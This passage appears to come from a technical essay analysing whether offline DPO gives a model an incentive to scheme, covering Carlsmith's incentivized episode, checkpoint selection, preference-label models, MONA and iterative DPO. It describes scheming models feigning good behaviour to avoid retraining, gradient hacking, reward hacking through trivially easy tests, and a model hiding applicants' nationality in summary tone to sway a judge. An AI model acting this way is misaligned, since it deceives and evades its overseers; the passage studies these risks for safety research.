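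5. So no consequence of its actions reaches a gradient, and its incentivized episode is empty.

The first premise is a definition, and it can reasonably be applied to DPO. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith mostly has reinforcement learning in mind, but he writes that the discussion largely carries over to other training signals, such as next-token prediction error. The fourth premise follows from the definition of offline methods, which draw no fresh samples from the policy during training (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025, *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*).

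The word "action" is the most open to doubt. If a model's internal computations count as actions, the episode isn't empty and would last until the end of the stored response, because the hidden state at token 10 affects the loss at token 50 and the gradient reflects that effect. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes this kind of looking ahead from looking ahead to consequences. Pretraining optimizes a model's accuracy over a whole text but is "consequence-blind", because the text is causally independent of anything the model does.

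A reader's comment on that post illustrates the difference. A network receives a number $x$ and has to predict the $x$-th Fibonacci number, then the next one. One part of the network makes the first prediction, and a smaller part, which can't compute Fibonacci numbers, makes the second. For $x = 10$, the first answer is 55. The first part could help by answering 55.0000000000034, with the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals, so that the smaller part would only have to add 55 and 34. Training never teaches this trick, because the smaller part receives the correct 55 from the data instead of the first part's answer. However, training does shape any computation that both parts share to serve both predictions.

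DPO training uses the stored token at every position, regardless of what the model would have written. From here on, an action means an output that something outside the network receives, such as a written token or a command sent to a tool.

### A test with two worlds

Suppose a stored prompt asks how to free up space on a full disk, and the preferred response recommends a command that deletes temporary files. If a software update had changed the command so that it deleted the user's photos instead, the stored texts and labels would be the same.

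Suppose two worlds have the same stored texts and labels but differ in what a response would cause. If a developer runs offline DPO in each world with the same random seed, every gradient will be the same, and so will the final model. A developer can use the same comparison to check whether a response's consequences affect the gradients in another training method.

PPO can give a different result. If the reward comes from running the command and inspecting the disk, the gradients in the two worlds differ as soon as the policy recommends the command. If the reward comes from a reward model that only reads the response, as it did for InstructGPT, the photos don't affect the gradient. But the reward model's score is also a consequence of writing the response, and changing the score changes the gradient. By this test, InstructGPT's incentivized episode therefore ends at the score, which is also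 where OpenAI says the episode ended.

DPO's labels were complete before training began, so nothing the current policy writes can change them, whereas PPO's score depends on what the current policy writes. This difference justifies holding the labels fixed in the test, even though a label does for DPO what a score does for PPO. The objection that fixing the labels predetermines the test's result does have force when the stored responses came from the model that DPO then trains.

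The test resembles a formal definition of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) roughly defines an agent as something that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there would go left if it knew the cheese had been moved there. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater began cooling the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen.

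By this standard, Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Offline DPO with fixed data doesn't adapt either. We would find adaptation only if we included the labelers, who might have preferred another command if they had known about the photos. Butlin makes a similar distinction in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, arguing that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, unlike those trained by supervised learning, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs.

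A language model trained offline can still respond to consequences, because it can learn to reason about them from fixed text. For example, if the prompt mentions that the command now deletes photos, a capable model will probably recommend something else. This is consistent with the test, which is about what can influence training.

### When the model wrote its own pairs

For LLM-jp-4, the SFT model ($M_0$) wrote the responses, another model scored them, and DPO then trained that same SFT model. Its responses therefore affected the labels, which influenced the gradients applied to its own parameters. For the responses $M_0$ wrote, the incentivized episode runs from the response to the label, and includes anything else the response caused in the meantime that could have affected the scoring model's output.

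The first update is even a reinforcement learning update. Let $w(y)$ be the probability that the labeler prefers response $y$ to another response from the same policy. At the first update the gradient weight is ½ for every pair. A response adds its log-probability gradient when it wins and subtracts it when it loses, so on average it counts $w - (1 - w) = 2w - 1$ times. There are two responses in a pair, and the constant −1 drops out because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. If both responses are ordinary samples from $M_0$, the average update direction is therefore

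$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = 2\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[w(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is a policy gradient in which the reward is the response's win rate. Keeping only the best and worst of four responses, as in LLM-jp-4's training, changes the formula, but the update still moves $M_0$ toward its own responses that did well.

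The equivalence ends there. If the developers had used batches of 128 pairs, two passes through the 154,561 pairs for the 8B model would have taken about 2,400 updates, and only the first update would have used responses from the current model. By the last update, the model might answer many of the prompts differently, and no one would have labeled the new answers.

Whether the model in training is the same agent that wrote the responses depends on how we define an agent. If an agent is a particular set of parameters, $M_0$ is gone after one update, and every later model learns from what a different agent did. If an agent can survive gradual change, as people do, then a single agent wrote all the responses and spent the rest of training learning from them. The definition matters little to the argument about scheming. Carlsmith describes a model that behaves well so that it "(or one of its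 successors)" can keep pursuing its goals, and $M_0$ could have that motive whether or not we call the later models $M_0$.

Offline DPO changes when the motive applies. Carlsmith borrows an example from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) in which a robot wants to reach location B, but developers are training it to reach A. It goes to A in two training episodes, because updates follow them, and to B in three later episodes, when its parameters no longer change. In the DPO version, every episode that leads to an update is over before the first update. The pairs for the 8B model came from more than 600,000 responses, four per prompt, all written by $M_0$ with the same parameters. A scheming $M_0$ would have had to behave well while writing all of them, and could have done nothing afterwards to affect the training.

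The model could also try to protect a trait by putting it in every response. If both responses in every pair have the trait, the labels can't favor responses without it. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, since it can't reinforce behavior that the policy never tries. Adding responses from other models to the DPO dataset would help, because some pairs would then have one response with the trait and one without it. These claims about DPO follow from the form of its loss and aren't experimental results.

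So the claim about the empty episode holds only for what the model might do from the first update on, not for responses that $M_0$ wrote beforehand.

### When another model or a person wrote them

This qualification doesn't apply to Olmo 3 Think. Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the responses in its preference pairs, and the training updated only Olmo 3, which had written none of them. The same is true when people write the responses. Rafailov and colleagues expected this to be common, since developers would rather reuse public preference data than generate and label their own.

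A model whose text is used to train another model could still have a stake in the outcome. Carlsmith's definition of scheming covers models that seek power for other AI systems, so a model that knew how its text would be used might write with that in mind. It would have an opportunity to influence the other model's goals, but the other model's training wouldn't give it any incentive to do so, because those gradients don't update its own parameters.

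The question is harder when the data contains text from an earlier version of the model or a very similar model. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that consequence-blindness partly breaks down when models train on text that language models generated or influenced, and leaves open how this affects the training goal. A model that recognizes its own style in the data might treat its present choices as evidence about what the data contains, but changing its behavior today would not change the stored text or the labels. The causal definition therefore still gives an empty episode, although it may miss something about how such a model would reason.

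### The gradient weight responds to the policy

In the DPO gradient, a pair's weight shrinks as the model's implicit rewards rank the pair correctly by a wider margin. The model can therefore affect how strongly a pair changes it, which looks like feedback.

The gradient weight is the same whether or not the command would delete photos, because it depends on the probabilities the policy gives to two stored texts, not on what either text would cause. In ordinary supervised learning, a classifier's gradient also depends on its own predictions and shrinks as they improve.

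One could treat assigning a probability as an action and the loss as its consequence. The incentivized episode would then be a single evaluation of one preference pair. Each update changes the parameters and therefore later losses, but the gradient for one pair doesn't include that effect, so the episode doesn't extend to the next pair.

In principle, a model could use the weight to protect itself from change. Widening the margin on a pair from 0 to 5 would cut that pair's weight to just over 1% of its starting value. But the model would have to rank the pair as the labeler did, by a wide margin, which is what the developers wanted. The danger would be a model that ranks the stored pairs this way but behaves differently in its own responses. The model would also need deliberate control over the probabilities it computes. Researchers call such manipulation gradient hacking, and Carlsmith lists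 it as a topic for further empirical work.

### Supervised fine-tuning and policy gradients

SFT on text that people wrote gets the same result as offline DPO in the two-worlds test, though the algebra can hide this. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient for a stored response $y^*$ as a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

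The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the model's response matches the stored one exactly and 0 otherwise. If the policy gives the stored response a probability of 1%, one sample in a hundred gets the reward, and dividing by the probability multiplies that sample's effect by 100. Averaging over samples gives the ordinary SFT gradient.

The right-hand side looks like reinforcement learning with a reward for reproducing the stored text, but training doesn't actually sample from the policy. Wu, Zhou and colleagues stress that the rewriting is only a tool for theoretical analysis, but it led them to multiply each token's loss by the token's probability, which cancels the division. This modified version doesn't need samples from the policy either. A 1.5B Qwen math model averaged 15.9% accuracy on five benchmarks before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after the modified version.

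Suppose a developer did draw the samples and reward exact matches. The average update would be the same, but the model would be acting, and changing the matching program's result would change the gradient. So sampling makes the incentivized episode non-empty. Whether an episode is empty depends on how training produces the gradient, and two methods can differ on this even if their average updates are the same.

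SFT can also train a model on responses it wrote itself, much like the pairs $M_0$ wrote. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary SFT as a special case in which every reward is +1 and the data is independent of the model. It contrasts this with methods that train a model on its own filtered responses. The table compares these methods under the test.

| Training method | When the trained model acts | Last consequence that can affect a gradient |
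|---|---|---|
| SFT on text by people | Never | None |
| SFT on the model's own filtered responses | Before training | Whether the response passes the filter |
| Offline DPO on another model's pairs | Never | None |
| Offline DPO on the starting checkpoint's pairs | Before the first update | The label |
| PPO with a reward model | Throughout training | The score |
| Policy gradient with a measured outcome | Throughout training | The outcome |

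### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers can usually save a model at several points during DPO training, try different values of $\beta$, have each version answer test questions, and keep the one that scores best. This is useful because performance can vary even within one pass through the data, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found.

If the tests used to choose which version to release run the recommended commands on a real computer, a version whose commands delete photos will lose to one whose commands don't. The effects of the commands can then change which version is released, even though they don't change any gradient.

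*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that an outer loop of selection can lead learners to influence the data they see later. In one experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best guess for both. However, guessing above 0.5 for one removes the randomness from the other at the next step, so a learner can make later predictions easier by accepting a worse score now. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this. With population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth, learners often did, especially in large populations.

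A learner in offline DPO can't use that trick, because its predictions don't change the later data. Picking a checkpoint is also a much weaker form of selection than population-based training, because it selects parameters once, at the end of a run, rather than copying successful parameters many times during the run. Choosing $\beta$ is less direct still, since $\beta$ only influences which parameters training finds.

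Carlsmith thinks outer loops may exert far less pressure than gradient descent. Picking the best of 16 checkpoints provides at most 4 bits of selection, equivalent to halving a set of possibilities four times. In a rough calculation about how training might rule out schemers, Carlsmith supposes that 100 gradient updates could each halve the remaining possibilities, for 100 bits in total. But gradient updates in DPO select only for traits that affect the probabilities of the stored texts. If a trait shows up only when the model acts, the 4 bits from picking a checkpoint may be the only selection on it.

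Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode by gradients, so under his definition it stays empty even when developers choose among checkpoints. But he also discusses outer loops as a source of pressure, and for safety purposes it makes sense to count them. A model that recognized the tests could behave well in order to be chosen, and its episode would last until the developers had scored its answers. Krueger and colleagues similarly describe offline training as a common but potentially brittle way to hide incentives from a learner.

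### Selection by consequences or by resemblance

Training can favor a motivation even without an incentive. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) propose a more general account in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They define *cognitive patterns* as computations within a model that influence its behavior, such as a habit of working out what a grader wants. A causal graph connects each pattern to the actions it causes, the actions to their results, and the results to whether the pattern still has influence when the model is deployed. The patterns most likely to drive a deployed model's behavior are those whose actions during training contribute most to their being selected.

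Three kinds of pattern can do equally well by this measure. Fitness-seekers want selection or something closely tied to it, such as reward. Schemers want long-term power and seek selection as a means to it. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the tests. All three can behave identically in training but very differently later. The account leaves out some influences that could matter a great deal, including a model's reflection on its own motivations.

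In offline DPO on pairs from another source, the model's patterns don't influence the actions in the training data. A pattern grows stronger if it raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, so training selects for resemblance to the stored winners in the respects that distinguish them from the losers. Suppose one pattern recommends whatever frees up space safely and another recommends whatever the popular guides recommend. If the command in those guides deletes photos, reinforcement learning on the measured outcome would favor the first pattern, but DPO on a stored pair whose winner contains the command would favor the second.

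A fitness-seeker loses some of its advantages in offline DPO, which involves no exploration. A comment on the forum post *Physics of RL* suggests that explicit reasoning about reward might help a model find effective strategies through exploration, which would strengthen the reward-seeking motive even if it works badly at first. Without exploration, a pattern of seeking the labeler's approval can still fit the stored labels, and training then selects it for the probabilities it gives to the stored responses.

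Selection for resemblance can also produce more than shallow imitation. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog points out that predicting text accurately requires a model to learn rich cognitive patterns. For example, being able to multiply helps a model continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. Similarly, predicting text by an author who is pursuing a goal may require computations that track the goal. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that even a consequence-blind model will predict power-seeking actions if it predicts power-seeking agents, although on that account the actions are aimed at gaining power for the simulated agent, not the model.

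Training on pairs from $M_0$ combines both kinds of selection. The judge evaluated responses that $M_0$ wrote, so the patterns that led to winning responses are strengthened as a consequence of their own actions. This happens for one set of responses, and after that training selects for resemblance to what $M_0$ wrote. With fresh samples, selection would again depend on the consequences of the model's actions. RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* describes modern post-training as many rounds of feedback and optimization, in which DPO is one of several interchangeable methods.

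### What an empty episode leaves open

If the incentivized episode is empty, every goal about consequences is a beyond-episode goal, from wanting the user to have more disk space in a minute to wanting to control every computer in the world next year. With PPO and a reward model, both goals would also concern events after the score, but the goal of getting a high score would not. In offline DPO, the only goals that are not beyond-episode are those that aren't about consequences, such as always answering in complete sentences.

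The term is then of very little use for understanding scheming. It was meant to identify goals that training doesn't directly correct through their consequences, but in offline DPO that applies to an ordinary helpful assistant as much as to a schemer. The comparison with SFT supports the same conclusion, since sampling from the model and rewarding exact matches would make the episode non-empty without changing the average update.

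An empty episode also doesn't limit which goals a model can learn. The forum post *Partial Agency* observes that a system could give shortsighted responses in training while its internal values were less shortsighted. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) argues from theorems and experiments that both DPO and RLHF make models care about every feature that correlates with true value in the training data, even if the labels are correct and the data unlimited. If the winning responses tend to be the ones that protect the user's long-term interests, concern for the long term is one such feature, as is anything else those responses have in common.

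An empty episode removes one reason to scheme. Carlsmith's schemer seeks reward in training to keep its goals from being changed, but once offline DPO has begun, none of its responses can earn reward or prevent a change. A schemer could still have reasons to behave well at other times, such as while generating pairs, during checkpoint tests or in a later stage of reinforcement learning. The same could be true of deployment, since Carlsmith assumes that developers may keep updating a model on its interactions with users.

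Offline DPO also limits what developers can do. In reinforcement learning, they can offer a model fewer coins now for more coins later, and train against it if it accepts. In offline DPO, they can only add pairs in which the winning response turns down the offer. A model that wants coins over all time can learn to give that response a high probability without ever having to give up a coin.

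## How far ahead the preference labels look

Once offline DPO has begun, the consequences of the model's responses can't affect its updates. The preference labels can still reflect consequences, because a labeler may prefer one piece of advice to another for how it reads, for what would probably happen to someone who followed it, or for what did happen to someone who followed it. In each case, the DPO loss gets the same input, a label showing which of two texts was preferred.

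### Two pieces of advice for a bakery

Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks how to make more money. Response A recommends raising prices by 15% and dropping the evening shift. Response B recommends leaving prices alone and spending most of this quarter's profit on a second oven and staff training.

A labeler who judges only the text compares the two responses on wording, arithmetic and relevance to the question. If response A is short and its arithmetic is correct while response B rambles, the labeler prefers A.

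A labeler who predicts consequences considers how each response would affect the bakery. One with retail experience might expect A to bring in money for a few months and then drive the regulars away, and might expect the oven to pay for itself within a year. That labeler would prefer B instead, even though it rambles.

The developer can also have two similar bakeries each follow one of the responses, then compare their accounts a year later. But if the city dug up the street outside the bakery with the new oven, A may win because of the roadworks. Outcome labels don't always take this long. A program can run two pieces of code in seconds, and a chatbot company can check the next day whether a user came back.

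Unless the developer records how each labeler decided, the dataset mixes these judgments. Suppose labelers who look ahead prefer B 80% of the time, and labelers who judge only the text prefer it 40% of the time. With half the labels from each group, B wins 60% of comparisons, and the best-fitting implicit reward is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher for B than for A. The gap would be 1.39 with only the first group and −0.41 with only the second. How much the learned reward on this prompt reflects what happens after the response therefore depends on who did the labeling and what instructions they had.

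### Partial return and regret

Researchers who work on learning from preferences have tried to formalize what a label on a short stretch of behavior expresses. The usual assumption is that people add up the rewards within the stretch, a sum known as its *partial return*, and tend to prefer the larger sum. For two segments $c_1$ and $c_2$,

$$p(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c_1} r - \sum_{c_2} r\Big)$$

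Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people don't judge this way. In one of their examples, a car speeds toward a brick wall in one clip and escapes a crash with a scrape in the other. The first clip has the higher partial return, since the scrape is penalized and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

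They propose that people respond to *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behavior. When nothing is left to chance,

$$\text{regret}(c) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{c} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is again the total reward that the best policy could still collect, this time without a penalty for diverging from a reference model. The future enters through $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$.

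In the bakery example, the segment is one quarter and the owner follows the advice exactly. Amounts are in units of $10,000. Under the best management, the bakery would earn 10 from now on.

| | Profit this quarter | Value of the bakery afterwards | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.2 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

A's partial return is 0.7 higher, so the partial-return model predicts that labelers will prefer A 67% of the time. B's regret is 0.7 lower, so the regret model predicts that they will prefer B 67% of the time. In both cases the label applies to a single quarter, but under the regret model it also depends on a judgment about every year that follows.

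A labeler may care less about later profit than about profit now. If later profit counts at a fraction $\gamma$ of its value, A is worth $1.2 + 8.0\gamma$ and B is worth $0.5 + 9.4\gamma$, so B wins only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. In the bandit reading, a whole response is a single action. Knox and colleagues point out that when a segment is a single action, the partial-return model predicts the same preferences for every discount factor, so it can't represent this dependence on $\gamma$.

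The two models agree when both segments start from the same state, end in a terminal state and involve no chance. Both responses in a DPO pair start from the same prompt. Whether they end in a terminal state depends on what the labeler cares about. The token-level derivation of DPO assumed that nothing of value comes after the end-of-sequence token, but for a labeler thinking about next year's profits, most of the value comes after it. The loss needs no change for such a labeler, because the implicit reward includes the expected future value along with the quality of the text.

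Observed outcomes can differ from predictions by chance. In the general version of regret, Knox and colleagues replace the actual result with the expected one, so a winning lottery ticket doesn't make buying it a good decision. The retailer's label on B is also based on the expected result, because nobody could have foreseen the roadworks. For labels based on what happened, they suggest that the simpler formula above, which includes the effects of luck, fits better.

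Their evidence comes from a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and most steps lose a point or two. Fifty people learned the rules, with points presented as dollars, and gave 1,812 preferences between pairs of short routes. The average prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which means the models typically gave the route people chose a probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favor the route that improved the van's position more.

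So people do consider what happens after a segment ends, at least in a small game where they have just learned the payoffs and can see the destination. The regret model assumes that labelers recognize good decisions. The researchers say this is less likely when labelers lack expertise, and advice for a bakery is much harder to judge than a van's route.

A preference label also depends on who the labeler assumes will act after the segment ends. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes an action followed by the best possible behavior from one followed by the behavior of the policy that took it. The labeler in the table assumed excellent management. An inexperienced owner might leave the new oven idle, in which case the bakery would be worth 7.0 afterwards whichever advice the owner took. A would then total 8.2 and B 7.5, so a labeler with this owner in mind would prefer A.

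### How a short label can teach foresight

Each response in a conversation affects what comes later, yet RLHF for chatbots has usually treated each response as a complete task. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) call this decision unexplained, because it amounts to ignoring all later turns. They also suggest why it works so well. If labels reflect regret, the scores learned from them approximate the *optimal advantage*, which is how much a response lowers the best achievable total for the rest of the conversation. A model that picks the highest-scoring response at each turn then already does what is best in the long run, without adding up rewards over later turns.

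This changes the conclusion about the birthday cake conversation, where labeling each turn as it arrived made the question about allergies less probable. A more experienced labeler might have preferred the question at turn 1 because of what it would probably reveal. Offline DPO on that turn would then have made the question more probable without any labels on later turns.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned this idea into a training method, known as CPL. They work in a version of reinforcement learning that gives the policy a bonus for randomness, weighted by a coefficient $\alpha$. In that setting the optimal advantage of an action is exactly $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. Substituting this into the regret model leaves a loss with only the policy in it:

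$$-\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\Big)$$

The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected segments. The resemblance to the DPO loss is no accident: Hejna and colleagues derive DPO as the special case in which each segment is a single action and both start from the same state. (A reference model enters if the penalty for diverging from it replaces the bonus for randomness.)

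The researchers tested CPL on six simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer. For each task, they cut segments of 64 steps from 2,500 episodes produced by policies that succeeded about half the time. A separate model that had learned to succeed every time supplied the labels by estimating each segment's regret. CPL never controlled a robot during preference training. With one comparison for every two segments, it did better than earlier methods, including one that learns a reward function and then applies offline reinforcement learning, in five of the six tasks.

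The labeler in this experiment already knew how to finish the task. The result therefore shows that a policy trained with an offline loss can learn the labeler's foresight from labels on short segments, but not that human labelers have such foresight. With 100 or 500 human preferences per dataset, CPL was at or near the top on two of four simulated walking and hopping datasets. On another, it scored 48, while the offline reinforcement learning method scored 72. The researchers suspect that the one person who labeled that dataset followed preset rules instead of judging regret.

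Partial return remains the more common assumption, partly because, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes, it makes learning a reward function simpler. For DPO, the choice mostly affects how to interpret what the model has learned, since the same code runs on the same labels under either assumption.

### Relying on foresight instead of outcomes

If labelers can supply foresight, a model doesn't have to learn it from outcomes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use this as a safety measure in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose each step for the total reward that follows, while a MONA agent considers only that step's own reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

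MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps to set up. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests that poor code could pass. MONA used the same rewards but didn't let the reward for the code influence how the model was trained to write tests. The resulting model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

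In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with MONA. When two applications differed only in the words "Welsh" and "English", the conventionally trained model kept the same facts in both but described one favorably and the other with suspicion.

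Farquhar and colleagues then based approval of each summary on the success of a loan decision that a frozen model made after reading it, instead of on the overseer's opinion. The summaries began to convey nationality again, this time to the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

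By that standard, the retailer's label is acceptable but a label based on the year-end accounts is not. The reason applies only partly to offline DPO, because a model that takes no actions can't discover a trick by trying it. A stored response may already contain one, though. For example, a version of B might also tell the owner to book next year's deposits as this year's income. The accounts would look excellent and the outcome label would favor this response, but a retailer who read the advice would probably reject it. DPO on the outcome labels would make this kind of advice more probable.

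Predictive labels have their own weakness, since offline DPO trained on them will favor advice that only sounds farsighted. MONA has a similar problem because it doesn't stop a model from winning approval with a single flattering or misleading step. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proposal by other researchers to counter flattery by showing the overseer a simulated outcome. For the bakery, a language model could describe how the next year might go under each response. The labeler would still be relying on a prediction, but would have something concrete to judge.

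Training on approval is also limited by how well people can foresee an action's results. Experts first took the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol for a blunder, so their approval would probably not have taught it that move. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation for future systems that people can't evaluate, and don't recommend MONA for current ones.

### Does a prediction count as part of the episode?

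Carlsmith discusses nearly the same situation with a company instead of a bakery. A developer wants a model that maximizes profit over the next year. Training it on many year-long episodes would take too long, so the developer rewards actions soon after the model takes them, based on whether they seem likely to raise profit. The model might learn to aim for good assessments from the developer. If the assessments are good enough and hard enough to manipulate, it might instead learn to aim for profit itself.

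Next year's profit is then a beyond-episode goal, because Carlsmith excludes predicted consequences from the incentivized episode. He considers a supervisor who predicts perfectly. The model acts, and the supervisor foresees how many gold coins will result and updates the model before any coins arrive. The gradients are the same as if the supervisor had waited and counted the coins. Carlsmith grants that the episode could plausibly include the coins, but he decides against defining it that way. He also notes that predictions are one way short episodes could produce a model with long-range goals.

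For offline DPO on another model's responses, this decision leaves the incentivized episode empty whatever the labels were based on. The kind of label still affects what the model learns. For example, suppose the retailer has marked B as preferred in a single pair, and two models have implicit rewards that match the table. The first model's margin follows the bakery's total value, giving a margin of +0.7 and a loss of 0.40, while the second's follows this quarter's profit, giving a margin of −0.7 and a loss of 1.10. Training pushes the second model toward the first. If the labeler had judged the text alone and chosen A, training would have pushed the first model toward the second.

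(If the starting checkpoint wrote the advice and the developer labeled it from the accounts, the checkpoint's incentivized episode covers the whole year.)

A commenter on Carlsmith's chapter objects to the concept for this reason, arguing that we know by definition which events cause the gradients, but not which goals those gradients favor. A developer with very good interpretability tools could look inside a model and reward the internal patterns that amount to caring about the distant future. Under Carlsmith's definition, this training would still put no direct pressure on the model to care about the distant future, even though that was its whole purpose. The commenter compares this to keeping $x$ small, which also keeps $x^2$ small, whichever of the two someone adjusts. The commenter proposes the term "incentivizing episode", which refers to the events that cause the gradients and leaves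 open which goals result.

Much of this is a dispute about the word "directly", which the new name would settle. Both sides agree that only events during training can shape the gradients, and that feedback on those events can favor a model with longer-range goals. Carlsmith even says that when the longer-term goal earns more reward, it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model toward it.

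Carlsmith's main reason to doubt that beyond-episode goals will arise depends on the lack of direct pressure toward them. The commenter replies that there is pressure toward a beyond-episode goal whenever high performance within the episode makes that goal more likely. This seems right, at least for DPO. With predictive labels, the winning texts are often the ones that recommend giving something up now, so Carlsmith's reason loses most of its force. The definition of an episode doesn't settle how strong the pressure is, but a developer could estimate it by finding the pairs in a preference dataset where a short-sighted ranking and a farsighted one disagree, and counting how often the farsighted choice won.

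### How fixed pairs could produce long-range goals

The most obvious route is preferred text that displays such a goal. B recommends patience to someone else, and a model can learn to give that advice without wanting anything for the bakery. A response in which the assistant says it wants the bakery to thrive for decades comes closer to stating the assistant's own goal. DPO can make either text more probable. Whether the model also acquires the motive, or only learns to talk as if it had one, depends on how it generalizes.

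Pretraining provides material for that generalization. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, a forum post, argues that a fine-tuned model is much more likely to reuse deceitful behavior it learned from human writing than to reinvent it, because the complicated parts already exist. The same reasoning applies to patience and ambition. Human writing includes many people who save for their children or plan a company's next decade, so a model that has learned to predict them can reuse that behavior when the winning responses favor long-term outcomes.

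Labels can also fail to distinguish a harmless long-range goal from a harmful one. Carlsmith notes that an evaluator may be able to tell that a company will probably be doing well in three years, but not whether it will harm others along the way. A reward based on the actual result would reflect that harm if someone measured it. In his profit example, the evaluator's view of the future, not the length of the episode, limits how far ahead the model is trained to look. He suspects that practice in thinking about the distant future makes scheming somewhat more likely, though he calls part of this intuition hazy. Pairs like the bakery's could provide the same practice without an episode.

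### Which failures should we expect from DPO?

*Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* argues that DPO shares most of reinforcement learning's worrying features. In reinforcement learning, feedback is sparse and the algorithm has to work out what led to it, so it can credit a deceitful strategy for successes and blame something else for failures. DPO strengthens or weakens everything in the network that affected the probability of the two responses, which the post says might make gradient hacking a little harder. But the post considers DPO just as likely as reinforcement learning to teach a model to exploit flawed rewards. If labelers slightly favor flattery, and the model associates flattery with deceit and candor with honesty, training could favor a policy of pretending to be honest.

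That scenario doesn't need exploration, so it could happen in offline DPO if the stored responses contain the flattery. "Just as likely" is harder to accept, because an offline model can't search for flaws in the labels that no stored response exploits. The post proposes locating the circuits for deceit in the pretrained model, checking them repeatedly during RLHF or DPO, and abandoning the run if they become more active. It doesn't report trying this.

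Another forum post, from 2026, classifies training methods by the source of their signal. In this view, imitation passes on human vices, automatic checkers produce models that satisfy the letter of a task by any means, and AI judges produce models that try to trick judges. DPO and RLHF both train on human approval, which typically fails by producing models that tell people what they want to hear.

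The prediction has some support, since DPO made Olmo 3 Instruct more sycophantic. The explanation fits less well, because the delta-learning pairs increased sycophancy more than the judged pairs did, even though no one had compared the responses in the delta-learning pairs. The DPO loss accepts labels from any source, so classifying DPO by its use of a human labeler is accurate for some datasets but not for the method in general.

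Neither measuring a trait such as sycophantic agreement nor the drop in refusals that Razin, Malladi and colleagues found after DPO reveals much about how far ahead a model's goals reach. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same prompts and responses, one with labels that judge only the text and one with predictive labels. Each copy would then manage a simulated business and choose between a smaller gain now and a larger one after three months, three years or thirty years. If the copy with predictive labels waits only about as long as the labelers would have, it has probably learned their discounting. If it waits thirty years when no labeler looked more than three years ahead, its goal reaches further ahead than the labels did.

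## Online and iterative DPO: sampling from the model again

The incentivized episode was empty because the dataset stayed the same throughout training. Many developers instead let the partly trained model write new responses, have a judge compare them, and continue training on the new pairs. The DPO loss works just as well on these pairs, but the model's responses can now affect its later updates.

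### How often the model writes new pairs

Versions of DPO differ in how long they train on the same text before replacing it.

| Schedule | Who wrote the text | Updates before new text arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Any source, before training | New text never arrives |
| Iterative | The model at the start of the round | Often hundreds |
| Semi-online | A recent copy of the model | Several |
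| Online | The current model | One |

The 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* calls iterative DPO an on-policy method. Strictly, this is true only of the first update in each round, just as offline DPO with pairs sampled from the SFT model is on-policy only for its first update.

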